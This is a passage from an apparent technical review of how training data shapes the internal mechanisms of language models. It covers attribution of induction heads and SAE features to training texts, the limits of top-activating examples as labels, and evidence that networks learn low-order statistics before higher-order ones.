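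Several checks strengthen the evidence for the effect on timing. The prefix-matching score measures only attention, so they also measured how far disabling the head lowered the 14M model's logit for *C* on strings in which *A B C* appears early and *A B* appears again at the end. This measure put the runs in the same order as the prefix-matching score. Rankings from different random seeds agreed closely. When they replaced the probe with one that measured attention alone, the texts it selected had less effect, so the value and output matrices hold useful information about which texts matter.

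A random text is a weak control for an XML file because the two differ in many ways besides their effect on induction heads. For a stricter comparison, Chen and colleagues built a set of texts with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the top-ranked texts, and accounted for domain and entropy (how unpredictable the tokens are). The texts selected by MDA still had the largest effect. Counting repeated pairs would therefore not have been enough to find them, even though *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) relates the appearance of these heads to how often tokens recur and how reliably the same token follows them.

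### What the influential texts contain

Many of the top-ranked texts for the 14M model look like noise. One is an XML file of colour settings, in which each entry holds a long block of encoded characters almost identical to the one before. Another consists of the letters "Aczg" repeated many times. Others include database records that repeat a university's name, coordinates and a long web link for each degree course. The top-ranked texts also include a short piece of PHP code and a topology question that repeats the same LaTeX expressions.

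The scores follow a power law, and the top 10% of texts account for about half of the total positive influence. These texts are, on average, about nine times as influential as the rest. But the rest still supply the other half, which fits the results of the deletion runs. Partly because influential texts are spread evenly over the window, Chen and colleagues propose that a head forms once enough of this influence has accumulated. If so, deleting the top 10% would roughly halve the rate of accumulation without stopping it.

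The same texts tend to influence several induction heads. In the 14M model, the three strongest induction heads shared many of their top texts with each other and far fewer with three heads of other kinds. Chen and colleagues also scored the 100,000 top texts for one induction head on every head in the model. Most heads of other kinds received scores about a tenth as large, so it is unlikely that the ranking simply picks out texts with large gradients throughout the model. Deleting or repeating the texts chosen for one induction head also changed the strength of the others.

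In the 14M model, no head's induction score changed by much more than 0.1, and most moved in the same direction. In the 160M model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger, as if they had taken over its role. A lower score for the chosen head therefore does not necessarily mean that the whole model copies less well.

### Does the head explain better in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text in its context to predict what comes next. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads play a major part in it generally, beyond literal copying. Much of their evidence was about timing, and MDA offered a way to change when the heads form. In the same deletion and duplication runs, Chen and colleagues measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a Wikipedia passage than on average over the first 50. This gap grew later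 when they delayed the head's formation and sooner when they sped it up. They call the result direct causal evidence for the link but concede that they cannot rule out hidden confounders.

The data are a confounder. Training on a file full of repeated XML reinforces every part of the network that helps predict repeated text, not only the chosen head. The experiment shows that the data affect both the head and the model's use of context, but not how much of the effect on context use is due to the head.

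Disabling heads in trained models is a more direct test of what they contribute. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In models above 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads had a visible effect on the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models below 160 million, the effect did not differ significantly from that of disabling random heads. Three of the four models that Chen and colleagues retrained are in this lower range. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that disabling the strongest induction head in Pythia-160M did more damage on an artificial copying task than disabling any of 24 random heads, but that disabling the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. So in models this small, repetitive data could well improve the use of context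 largely through parts of the network other than induction heads.

The link is weaker still if in-context learning means few-shot learning, in which the model works out a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. The two groups barely overlap, but heads that score highly as one kind tend to score fairly highly as the other. When the researchers disabled induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell by about as much as when they disabled random heads. This may partly explain why Crosbie and Shutova, who did not separate the two kinds, found that disabling induction heads removed most of the benefit of examples on language tasks.

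Many function-vector heads behave like induction heads earlier in training, so models might have to pass through an induction stage. To test this, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one of them, they left out the loss on any token that completes a pair already seen in the context, which is the kind of token an induction head can predict. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens. Only one of that model's 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

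The model became much worse at copying. After 5,000 steps it could continue a repeated random string 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 93.5% for a control that left out the same number of tokens at random. Yet on 34 few-shot tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a country's capital, its final average accuracy was 19.5%, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. When Şahin and colleagues made sure the answer never appeared among the examples, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%. These results come mainly from one training run per condition, though two further seeds and a larger model showed similar trends.

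The results were very different for the gap in loss between early and late tokens. It jumped in the ordinary model, as usual, but worsened over training in the model that had little reason to copy. The two models did not differ significantly at positions where copying could not help, so this score mostly measures copying. Chen and colleagues used such a score, so their experiment gives good evidence that repetitive texts speed up the formation of the induction head and copying from context, but little evidence about few-shot learning.

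Few-shot learning may also depend on another property of the same texts. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) examined pairs of phrases in one passage that follow a similar template. Removing these parallel structures from the training data of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters significantly reduced few-shot performance, and they mattered more than repeated token sequences. XML files and database records contain plenty of both, so extra copies of these texts could improve few-shot learning without involving induction heads. An experiment could test this by inserting the influential texts while keeping induction heads disabled throughout training. If in-context learning still improved early, the heads could not be the reason.

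### Making synthetic texts with the same effect

If repeated structure is what matters, artificial texts with that structure should also make a head form sooner. Chen and colleagues took the 2,000 most influential texts for the 14M model and had a large language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe their patterns as templates, which produced about 900 distinct ones. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a short program for each template to generate new texts. The researchers added 100,000 of these texts to the training data for the 14M model, 20,000 each for the 31M and 70M models, and 10,000 for the 160M model.

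| Model trained | Source of the templates | Induction score without synthetic texts | With synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | Pythia-14M | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-31M | Pythia-14M | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| Pythia-70M | Pythia-14M | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| Pythia-160M | Pythia-14M | 0.508 | 0.558 |
| Pythia-160M | Pythia-160M | 0.508 | 0.521 |

The scores come from the end of the training interval, so they show how far each head had developed by a fixed step, not whether it would be stronger after full training. In the largest model, templates from the smallest model worked better than the largest model's own. If this result holds, small models could be used to design data for large ones with less compute, but it is based on only one pair of figures, 0.558 and 0.521.

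In the 14M model, Chen and colleagues also varied the number of inserted texts and compared synthetic texts with natural influential ones. Synthetic texts worked better up to 50,000, but natural texts worked better at 100,000, probably because they vary more than the generators' limited stock of patterns. The 14M result in the table used 100,000 synthetic texts, so natural texts might have raised the score further. Natural texts worked better when spread over 500 steps than when inserted all at once, but for synthetic texts the better schedule depended on how many were inserted.

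In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested whether a model gains anything useful from an earlier or stronger induction head. They used a cruder kind of synthetic data, in which each snippet was a string of 20 random tokens followed by a copy of itself, and trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. All models of the same size trained with the same amount of compute.

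In the two smaller models, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than with natural text alone. Few-shot accuracy on standard benchmarks hardly changed, and the largest model did best without the snippets on simple tasks such as giving the next item in a sequence. The snippets also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 21.8 to 25.8 in the smallest model and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest.

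Sabry and Belz then disabled the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. Accuracy on the simple tasks fell by 22.6% in the smallest model trained on natural text, but by only 4.9% in the one trained with copied snippets. In the billion-parameter models, it fell by 19.5% and 14.5% respectively. The snippets had produced heads that scored well on the monitoring metric, but the models relied on them less. Some of the harm to prediction may have occurred because the snippets displaced natural text. Random strings also lack the varied structure of the templates that Chen and colleagues used.

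Training on snippets whose second half was the first half reversed produced hardly any heads that copy backwards. The highest score for such heads at any size was about 0.04, in a model trained on forward copies. Filling the data with a pattern is evidently not enough to make a head for it form.

### Influence through other parts of the network

MDA counts only the chosen head's weights, so its scores for an induction head ignore a text's effect on the previous-token head that the induction head relies on. This omission is worst while the previous-token head is still weak, which is when texts that strengthen it matter most to the circuit. For example, suppose the whole circuit's strength is $f = ab$, where $a$ is the strength of the previous-token head and $b$ that of the induction head, and at some checkpoint $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$. A text that raises both by 0.01 increases $f$ by about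 $0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.007$. Counting only the change in $b$ gives 0.002.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that MDA does not trace these indirect effects. Their check on other heads shows that the ranking is specific to induction, but it can't identify texts the ranking missed. A fuller test would insert the texts that rank highest for the previous-token head and measure how soon the induction head forms.

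Chen and colleagues also ran MDA on two larger models, OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, which took 80 and 384 hours on A100 graphics processors. Pythia-14M had taken 11.6 hours, so the 7B model needed about 33 times as much computing time for 500 times as many parameters. Exact repetition was less common among the top-ranked texts, which included alphabetical word lists, a list of television episodes, tables of monthly figures and lists of similar search phrases. They suggest that induction heads in larger models respond to more abstract kinds of repetition. However, they did not retrain either OLMo model, so it is unknown whether deleting the top-ranked texts would delay an induction head in models above 160 million parameters. Their results for features of a sparse autoencoder also consist only of example texts.

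## Did the texts that most activate a feature create it?

Researchers usually label a feature by running the finished model over a large collection of text and looking at the passages that activate the feature most. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the standard procedure. One language model writes a short description of what the passages share, and another uses the description to predict where the feature will activate in new text. If the passages are full of LaTeX, researchers call the feature "the LaTeX feature", but this doesn't show that the model acquired it by training on LaTeX.

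Activation measures how the trained network responds to a text, while influence measures how training on the text changed the weights. A text can activate a feature without having been in the training data. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses a model that writes new texts to activate a chosen direction. These texts were written after training, so they can't have created the features they activate. Yet for most of 512 SAE features, they activated the feature about as strongly as the best passage in a corpus of 10 million tokens, though for 11% they did not activate it at all.

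Activation also misses part of what a language model learns from, because at any token it depends only on the text so far, whereas the loss also depends on the next token. Two passages that differ only in their next word activate every feature equally up to that point, but training on them changes the weights differently.

### A model with one weight

Take a model with a single weight $w$ that gives an input $x$ the label 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-wx})$, and call $wx$ the activation. If the correct label is 1 and $x$ is positive, the gradient of the loss has size

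$$\left|\frac{dL}{dw}\right| = \frac{x}{1+e^{wx}}.$$

The table compares an input of 10 with an input of 0.5 as training raises the weight from 0 to 1.

| Weight | Activation, input 10 | Gradient, input 10 | Activation, input 0.5 | Gradient, input 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.38 | 3.8 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

With only one weight, all examples share the same curvature, so the gradients alone determine which example has more influence. At weight 1, the input of 10 activates the unit 20 times as strongly as the input of 0.5 but has about 1/400 of the influence, because the model already assigns it the correct label with near certainty and its gradient is nearly zero. At weight 0, the input of 10 had 20 times the influence of the other. Much of the unit's early growth came from this input, which an influence score computed from the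 final weights would miss. Activations at weight 0 would not have revealed this either, because both were zero.

The label matters too. If the correct label for the input of 10 were 0, its activation would be the same, but its gradient at weight 1 would be almost 10, and training on it would push the weight down. A top activator can therefore be an early cause of a feature, have hardly any effect on it, or weaken it.

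### Do top examples at least describe the feature?

Top examples can mislead even as descriptions of what a feature responds to. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and found the ones that most activated individual neurons in its final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each group alone would have suggested a clear but different label for the neuron.

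To find out how common this was, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences: the top sentences for 25 random neurons, the top sentences for 33 random directions in activation space, and 29 sets of random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The result for random directions is more damaging, because training had not singled out these directions, yet annotators found patterns in their top sentences about as often as in those of neurons.

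Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion largely to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each collection occupies its own region of that space, and sentences close together in it tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to come from one cluster and resemble each other, whether or not the network uses that direction.

Top examples do help people predict strong activations. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Inception V1, an image classifier. In the first of two experiments, 10 participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated one of the network's feature maps, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time after seeing natural photographs, 82% after seeing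 synthetic images optimised to activate the feature map, and close to chance (50%) with no examples. However, the two photographs always came from opposite extremes of activation, so the experiment doesn't show that people could predict activations in the middle of the range.

Labels for SAE features have problems similar to those of neuron labels, even though the features are meant to be easier to interpret. Tian and colleagues took features from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and had a language model write new texts in the style of each feature's activating passages. They then measured how often the feature activated on the new texts. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored very well, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real activating passages,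 compared with 83% of those that did activate it. So about 6% of the well-labelled features respond to something narrower than their examples suggest.

A feature can be narrower than its label. Neuronpedia, a public library of features, labelled one as responding to third-person singular verbs, but *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that it actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *FADE* (2025) attributes gaps in some SAE labels to the dataset used for labelling, which omitted concepts such as the newline.

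The scores that researchers use to check labels are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the language model that wrote the description, and the wording of the description. For one common score on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Average scores changed little, but on three of the four scores tested, the ten or twenty highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as chance would predict, or less. With a different draw, a researcher picking a few well-labelled features to trace back to the training data could easily have picked others.

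### Comparing activating and causal examples

No large study appears to have ranked the same training texts by activation and by influence for many language-model features, and then retrained without the top texts from each ranking. The existing evidence comes from small experiments that answer parts of the question.

Chen and colleagues applied Mechanistic Data Attribution to two SAE features in Pythia-70M. The top-ranked texts for one feature contained LaTeX and other mathematical notation. Those for the other contained many line breaks, and included arithmetic exercises and an index with entries on *Australopithecus*. One would expect texts like these to activate the two features. But Chen and colleagues showed only three texts per feature, did not compare those texts with the ones that most activate the feature, and did not retrain the model without them.

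The method also has a problem with SAE features that it does not have with attention heads. Chen and colleagues suggest computing gradients over the feature's own encoder and decoder weights. These weights belong to the SAE, which is usually a separate network trained on the activations of a finished model. They affect the model's loss only if the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations. Even then, the gradient measures how a text would change the SAE's weights for that feature, not how the text changed the model. Tracing how the feature formed would require gradients over the model's own weights in the layers below the SAE.

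The closest thing to a retraining test comes from image models. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) studied the concept of a sharp transition between fine detail and a smooth area. Their examples of it were the 0.001% of ImageNet photographs that most activated certain neurons in Inception V1. They trained a different network, ResNet-18, on a tenth of ImageNet, and fitted a linear classifier (a probe) to detect the concept in its activations. They then used the attribution method TRAK to identify the training images that most influenced the probe's predictions.

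Konz and colleagues removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 most influential images, retrained the networks and fitted new probes. Even the largest removal, about 8% of the training set, left the probes' accuracy unchanged. The same was true for a second concept, snakes. They conclude that the network learns a concept from a broad range of examples instead of a few special ones. This fits the finding that attention heads still form after researchers delete the most influential tenth of the texts.

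The test was too coarse to rule out smaller effects. The validation set for the first concept had only 20 images, so one changed answer would move accuracy by five percentage points. The researchers measured accuracy only after training, so they would have missed a delay in learning. They also did not remove the top-activating images for comparison. Their snake results do suggest that the images that show a concept can differ from the images that cause a model to learn it. In an early layer, the most influential images had snake-like textures, and whole snakes became important only in deeper layers.

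In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) built a case where the cause of a model's error is absent from the input. They added a red square to every training image of a sheep and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The model learned to rely on the square, so it often mistook sheep without one for cows. Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that matter to a prediction, mostly highlighted the sheep in a misclassified test image. It could not highlight the square because the image did not contain one.

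To find the cause, Bacha and George scored each training image by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the test image's gradient. They then differentiated this score with respect to the training image's pixels to map the regions responsible for the score. The most influential images showed sheep with the square, and the maps highlighted the square.

They tested such maps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of a training image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, trained on the altered image for one step, and measured the loss on the test image. Across 1,000 pairs of images, keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the test loss by 0.078, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels, and was no longer statistically significant at 70%. This is good evidence that the maps locate useful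 pixels, but the experiment tested predictions rather than individual features, and a single training step is a much weaker test than retraining.

Activation can also be a poor guide to which features matter for an output. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) ranked SAE features in a model that answers questions about images, once by activation and once by influence summed over training examples. On one dataset, removing the 256 most active features changed 8.3% of the answers, while removing the 256 most influential changed 38.3%. The experiment compares features with each other, so it doesn't show which training examples created them.

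In some systems, "training data attribution" means a search for similar texts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built an index of about 11 billion passages from the training data of their model, Steerling-8B. A separate text encoder turns each passage into a vector, and the search returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. In a test that used indexed passages as queries, the search returned the passage itself among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search works, but similarity to a query is no better evidence of causation than high activation is.

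### Following features through training

A retraining test for features would also require recognising the same feature in two models. This is hard with ordinary SAEs because, as van der Ben and colleagues point out, SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different features. Comparing checkpoints of one model raises the same problem, which a crosscoder addresses by learning a single dictionary for several checkpoints.

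Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Write $a^{c}(x)$ for the activations at checkpoint $c$ on token $x$. The crosscoder combines all the checkpoints into one set of feature activations $f(x)$, and then reconstructs each checkpoint separately:

$$f(x) = g\Big(\sum_{c} W^{c}_{\text{enc}}\, a^{c}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{c}(x) = W^{c}_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^{c}_{\text{dec}},$$

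where $g$ sets weak activations to zero. Each feature has its own decoder vector at every checkpoint. The training objective penalises long decoder vectors, so a feature's vector shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature does not help with reconstruction. Its length therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present. As a check, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The longer the decoder vector, the smaller the probe's error, with an average correlation of $-0.87$.

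Some features existed in the randomly initialised network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31 across 100 features). A language model rated each feature's complexity from the ten passages that most activated it, so this result is subject to the limitations of using such passages to describe features. The passages came from SlimPajama, whereas Pythia was trained on the Pile, so some of them may never have been in Pythia's training data.

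Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report that features for particular subjects emerge at identifiable points in training and at particular model sizes. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured when features become important for subject-verb agreement by estimating how much setting a feature to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb, and comparing this effect across checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, a feature for the token "man" had 52% of its combined effect at 1 billion training tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. A feature can evidently lose its role in a task and regain it later, so training may not have created the feature that researchers find at the end at any single moment.

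The causal claims in these studies are about how features affect the model's output. Ge and colleagues, for example, could disrupt or restore performance on simple tasks by removing or keeping a few dozen features. How data affects features is a separate question, and timing helps only a little in answering it. A document that the model was first trained on after a feature formed can't have caused that feature to form. But timing can rarely rule out a whole type of text, because pretraining usually mixes documents of every kind throughout the run. The model trains on LaTeX, for instance, before, during and after the period when a LaTeX feature forms.

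Crosscoders could still help attribution by showing at which checkpoints to measure influence. In the one-weight example, the top activator's gradient was large only while the weight was small. For real features, researchers would need to use the feature's direction at each checkpoint rather than its final direction. Ge and colleagues found that most feature directions changed so sharply around step 1,000 that the directions before and after were nearly orthogonal. An influence score that applied the final direction to a checkpoint from before that change would therefore measure something almost unrelated to the feature.

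## In what order do networks learn the statistics of their data?

Crosscoders can show when a feature appears, but that timing rarely identifies the documents responsible. Researchers have had more success linking the timing to statistics of the whole dataset. Networks usually learn lower-order statistics, which relate fewer variables, before higher-order ones.

First-order statistics are averages, such as the mean brightness of each pixel in photographs of frogs. Second-order statistics relate pairs of variables, such as the covariance of two pixels, which measures whether they tend to be bright together. Higher-order statistics relate three or more variables. In text, the frequencies of single tokens (unigrams) are first-order, those of adjacent pairs (bigrams) are second-order, and those of longer n-grams, sequences of $n$ tokens, are higher-order. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) proved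 in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* that this correspondence is exact. If each token is represented as a list with a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, the frequency of "the dog" is the average product of the entry for "the" at one position and the entry for "dog" at the next.

Some patterns don't appear in low-order statistics. Take three bits, where the first two are random and the third is 1 only when they differ. The possible strings are 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with probability 1/4. Every bit is 1 half the time, and every pair of bits takes its four possible values equally often, so the averages and pairwise statistics match those of three fair coin flips. But any two bits determine the third. If we write 0 as $+1$ and 1 as $-1$, the product of all three is always $+1$, whereas for coin flips it averages zero. A network that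 had learned only the averages and pairwise statistics would guess the third bit correctly half the time.

### Training on simplified copies of the data

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, began with a single artificial neuron that separates two classes of points. Write $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the class means and $\Sigma$ for the covariance within the classes. Expanding the training equations in powers of the weights gives a series of classifiers, of which the first two are

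$$w^{(0)} \propto \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad w^{(1)} \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Suppose the class means differ by 1 in each of two uncorrelated coordinates, and one coordinate has four times the variance of the other. The first classifier weights both coordinates equally, while the second classifier gives the noisier coordinate a quarter of the weight it gives the other. The next useful correction depends on fourth-order statistics. In simulations, the neuron moved towards these classifiers in the same order. Its decision boundary was a straight line throughout, so it came to depend on more complex statistics without learning more complex functions.

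This analysis is hard to extend to deeper networks, so Refinetti and colleagues trained such networks on simplified copies of CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes. For the simplest copy, they drew each class's images from a Gaussian distribution with that class's mean and covariance. For closer copies they used images from generative networks, because no distribution can match the data's statistics up to some order above the second and have no structure at higher orders. They trained a ResNet-18 on each copy from the same starting weights and tested it on real photographs.

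| Training images | What they reproduce | Accuracy matched training on real images for |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian samples | mean and covariance of each class | about 50 steps |
| Images from ten generative adversarial networks, one per class | also some higher-order structure | about 1,000 steps |
| Images from a diffusion model | higher-order structure more accurately | about 2,000 steps |

Four other architectures, including a vision transformer, also learned in this order. So did a ResNet-18 pretrained on another image collection, though faster, so random starting weights are unlikely to cause the ordering. But the order of a statistic is only a rough guide to whether a network is using it. The two more realistic copies probably differ in their third-order statistics, yet their accuracy curves stayed together long after separating from the Gaussian copy's curve. Refinetti and colleagues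 infer that only part of the higher-order structure matters at that stage of training.

### Editing the test data

Two networks can have the same accuracy while relying on different cues, so Belrose and colleagues trained networks on real images and tested them on synthetic ones throughout training. If a network uses only low-order statistics, giving images from one class the low-order statistics of another should change its predictions, and removing higher-order information should not lower its accuracy.

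To edit the images, they used optimal transport, which finds the smallest average change that gives one set of data the statistics of another. In one dimension, suppose class $P$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and class $Q$ has mean 5 and standard deviation 3. The map is $x \mapsto 5 + 3(x-2)$, so a value of 3 becomes 8. For images it is

$$T(x) = A(x - \mu_P) + \mu_Q,$$

where the matrix $A$ replaces the factor of 3 and converts the covariance of $P$ into that of $Q$. A simpler edit changes only the distribution of each pixel. Applied to a photograph of a Pekinese dog with goldfish as the target, it left the dog recognisable but made its fur reddish.

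The networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 65,536 steps. The simpler edit was most effective at about step 512. When the edit also changed covariances, one type of network assigned over 40% of the images to the target class after 1,024 steps, compared with 10% by chance. The edits then lost their effect, and accuracy on the target class often fell below chance.

Belrose and colleagues removed higher-order information by generating images that were as random as possible given chosen low-order statistics. For the parity strings, this would produce all eight combinations of three bits equally often. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on images that matched only first-order statistics than on images that also matched covariances. On some datasets, networks early in training classified the first-order images better than real ones. To a person, synthetic CIFAR-10 images that match both kinds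 of statistics look nothing like the objects in their class.

They repeated the test on Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using text generated from the unigram and bigram frequencies of the training corpus. Loss on this text reached a low between steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigrams than for bigrams. It then rose until about step 1,024, which suggests that the models' predictions had come to depend on structure that the synthetic text lacked. Ge and colleagues found a sharp change in feature directions at about the same point in training, so the two may be connected.

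The loss later fell again, probably because the models had learned to infer the synthetic text's statistics from the passage itself. After step 8,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's predictions for bigram text began to get better as each passage went on. The evidence for this explanation is that this change and the fall in loss happened at about the same time.

Belrose and colleagues also suggest why low orders come first. A Taylor expansion around the mean input $\mu$ splits the expected loss into one term per order:

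$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = \sum_{k} \frac{1}{k!}\,\Big\langle \nabla^k L(\mu),\; \mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)^{\otimes k}\big]\Big\rangle.$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and summing the products. The factor $1/k!$ divides the third-order term by 6 and the fourth-order term by 24, so low-order terms dominate at the start of training unless the derivatives grow quickly with order. This argument is only an intuition, and it applies to untrained networks rather than the whole of training.

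### Further tests and possible exceptions

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints with n-gram probabilities computed from the models' training data. The correlation peaked first for single words, then for two-word sequences, and so on up to five words. The pattern also held for Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers, so the order does not depend on standard attention.

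A correlation with bigram probabilities can exaggerate how much a model has learned about pairs, because

$$\log p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \log p(x_t) + \mathrm{PMI}(x_t; x_{t-1}).$$

The last term, the pointwise mutual information, measures how much more likely a token is after its predecessor than in general. A model that has learned only token frequencies gets the first term right. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trained probes to read these quantities from activations, and found unigram probabilities the easiest to recover and the pure mutual-information terms much harder. However, Michaelov and colleagues also found that correlations with shorter n-grams fell as correlations with longer ones rose, which word frequencies alone would not explain.

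Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, separated the orders more cleanly and included relations between tokens that are not adjacent. They used a simplified transformer, whose depth limits how many tokens it can relate, to make copies of a text collection. With one layer it can relate two tokens, with two layers three, and with three layers five. They trained an ordinary BERT-like model on the original text and tested it on the copies. The model's loss was similar on all the copies for about the first 20 passes through the data. It levelled off on the low-order copies after about 60 passes but kept falling on the high-order copy.

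They also trained the simplified transformer on artificial data with four-way relations. The loss of a three-layer version plateaued at the lowest value achievable with pairs, then again at the lowest value achievable with triples. The weights changed in the last layer first, then the middle layer, then the first layer. In a two-layer version, the first layer's gradient is multiplied by the second layer's weights, so it is near zero until the second layer has learned something. An influence score computed early in training would therefore come almost entirely from the last layer of such a network, whatever the training example contained.

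Image models also seem to learn pairwise correlations before higher-order ones. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) found that networks use the amplitudes of an image's frequency components, which determine its pairwise correlations, before their phases, which carry higher-order correlations. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026), image generators began to use higher-order correlations after about 1,000 training steps.

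*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained transformers on artificial grammars with narrow categories of words nested inside broad ones. The models first treated each broad category as uniform and only later distinguished the narrower categories within it. This counts against the idea that networks always learn local patterns first and build abstractions from them. It is still compatible with the ordering by number of variables, because a broad category can appear in simple statistics.

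A rival explanation for the ordering, suggested by *Position* (2026), is that networks may learn frequent patterns first, and that these patterns happen to be easy to describe with low-order statistics. The two explanations are hard to separate using natural text, because every occurrence of a three-token sequence also contains both of its two-token parts, so the longer sequence is never more common than either part.

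### The stages of a small transformer

These experiments track statistics that the researchers chose in advance. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead divided a training run into stages and then looked for what the model had learned in each. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens.

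They estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC), the measure of complexity from singular learning theory, at checkpoints throughout the run. They smoothed the curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and placed the boundaries between stages at plateaus, where the slope was zero or came closest to zero within a set tolerance.

| Steps | What changed in the model |
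|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned to predict from bigram frequencies |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common three- and four-token sequences and began to use token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads strengthened |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model became better at using context |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

At the first boundary, the model's predictions came closest to the bigram frequencies, within 0.3 nats of the best possible score. The heads that would become previous-token and induction heads began working together in the second stage, before their attention patterns changed measurably. Texts from that stage may therefore have contributed to the circuit even though the scores usually used to measure it were still low.

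The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different random seeds, but in three runs the method split the last stage further. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance. A one-layer model also reached its best bigram score at step 900, but that step was its second boundary rather than its first. Hoogland and colleagues searched for changes that coincided with the boundaries, which makes some matches likely. They do not claim that the stages are universal, and they say their small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens may have made the bigram stage unusually prominent.

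### Which data produce induction heads?

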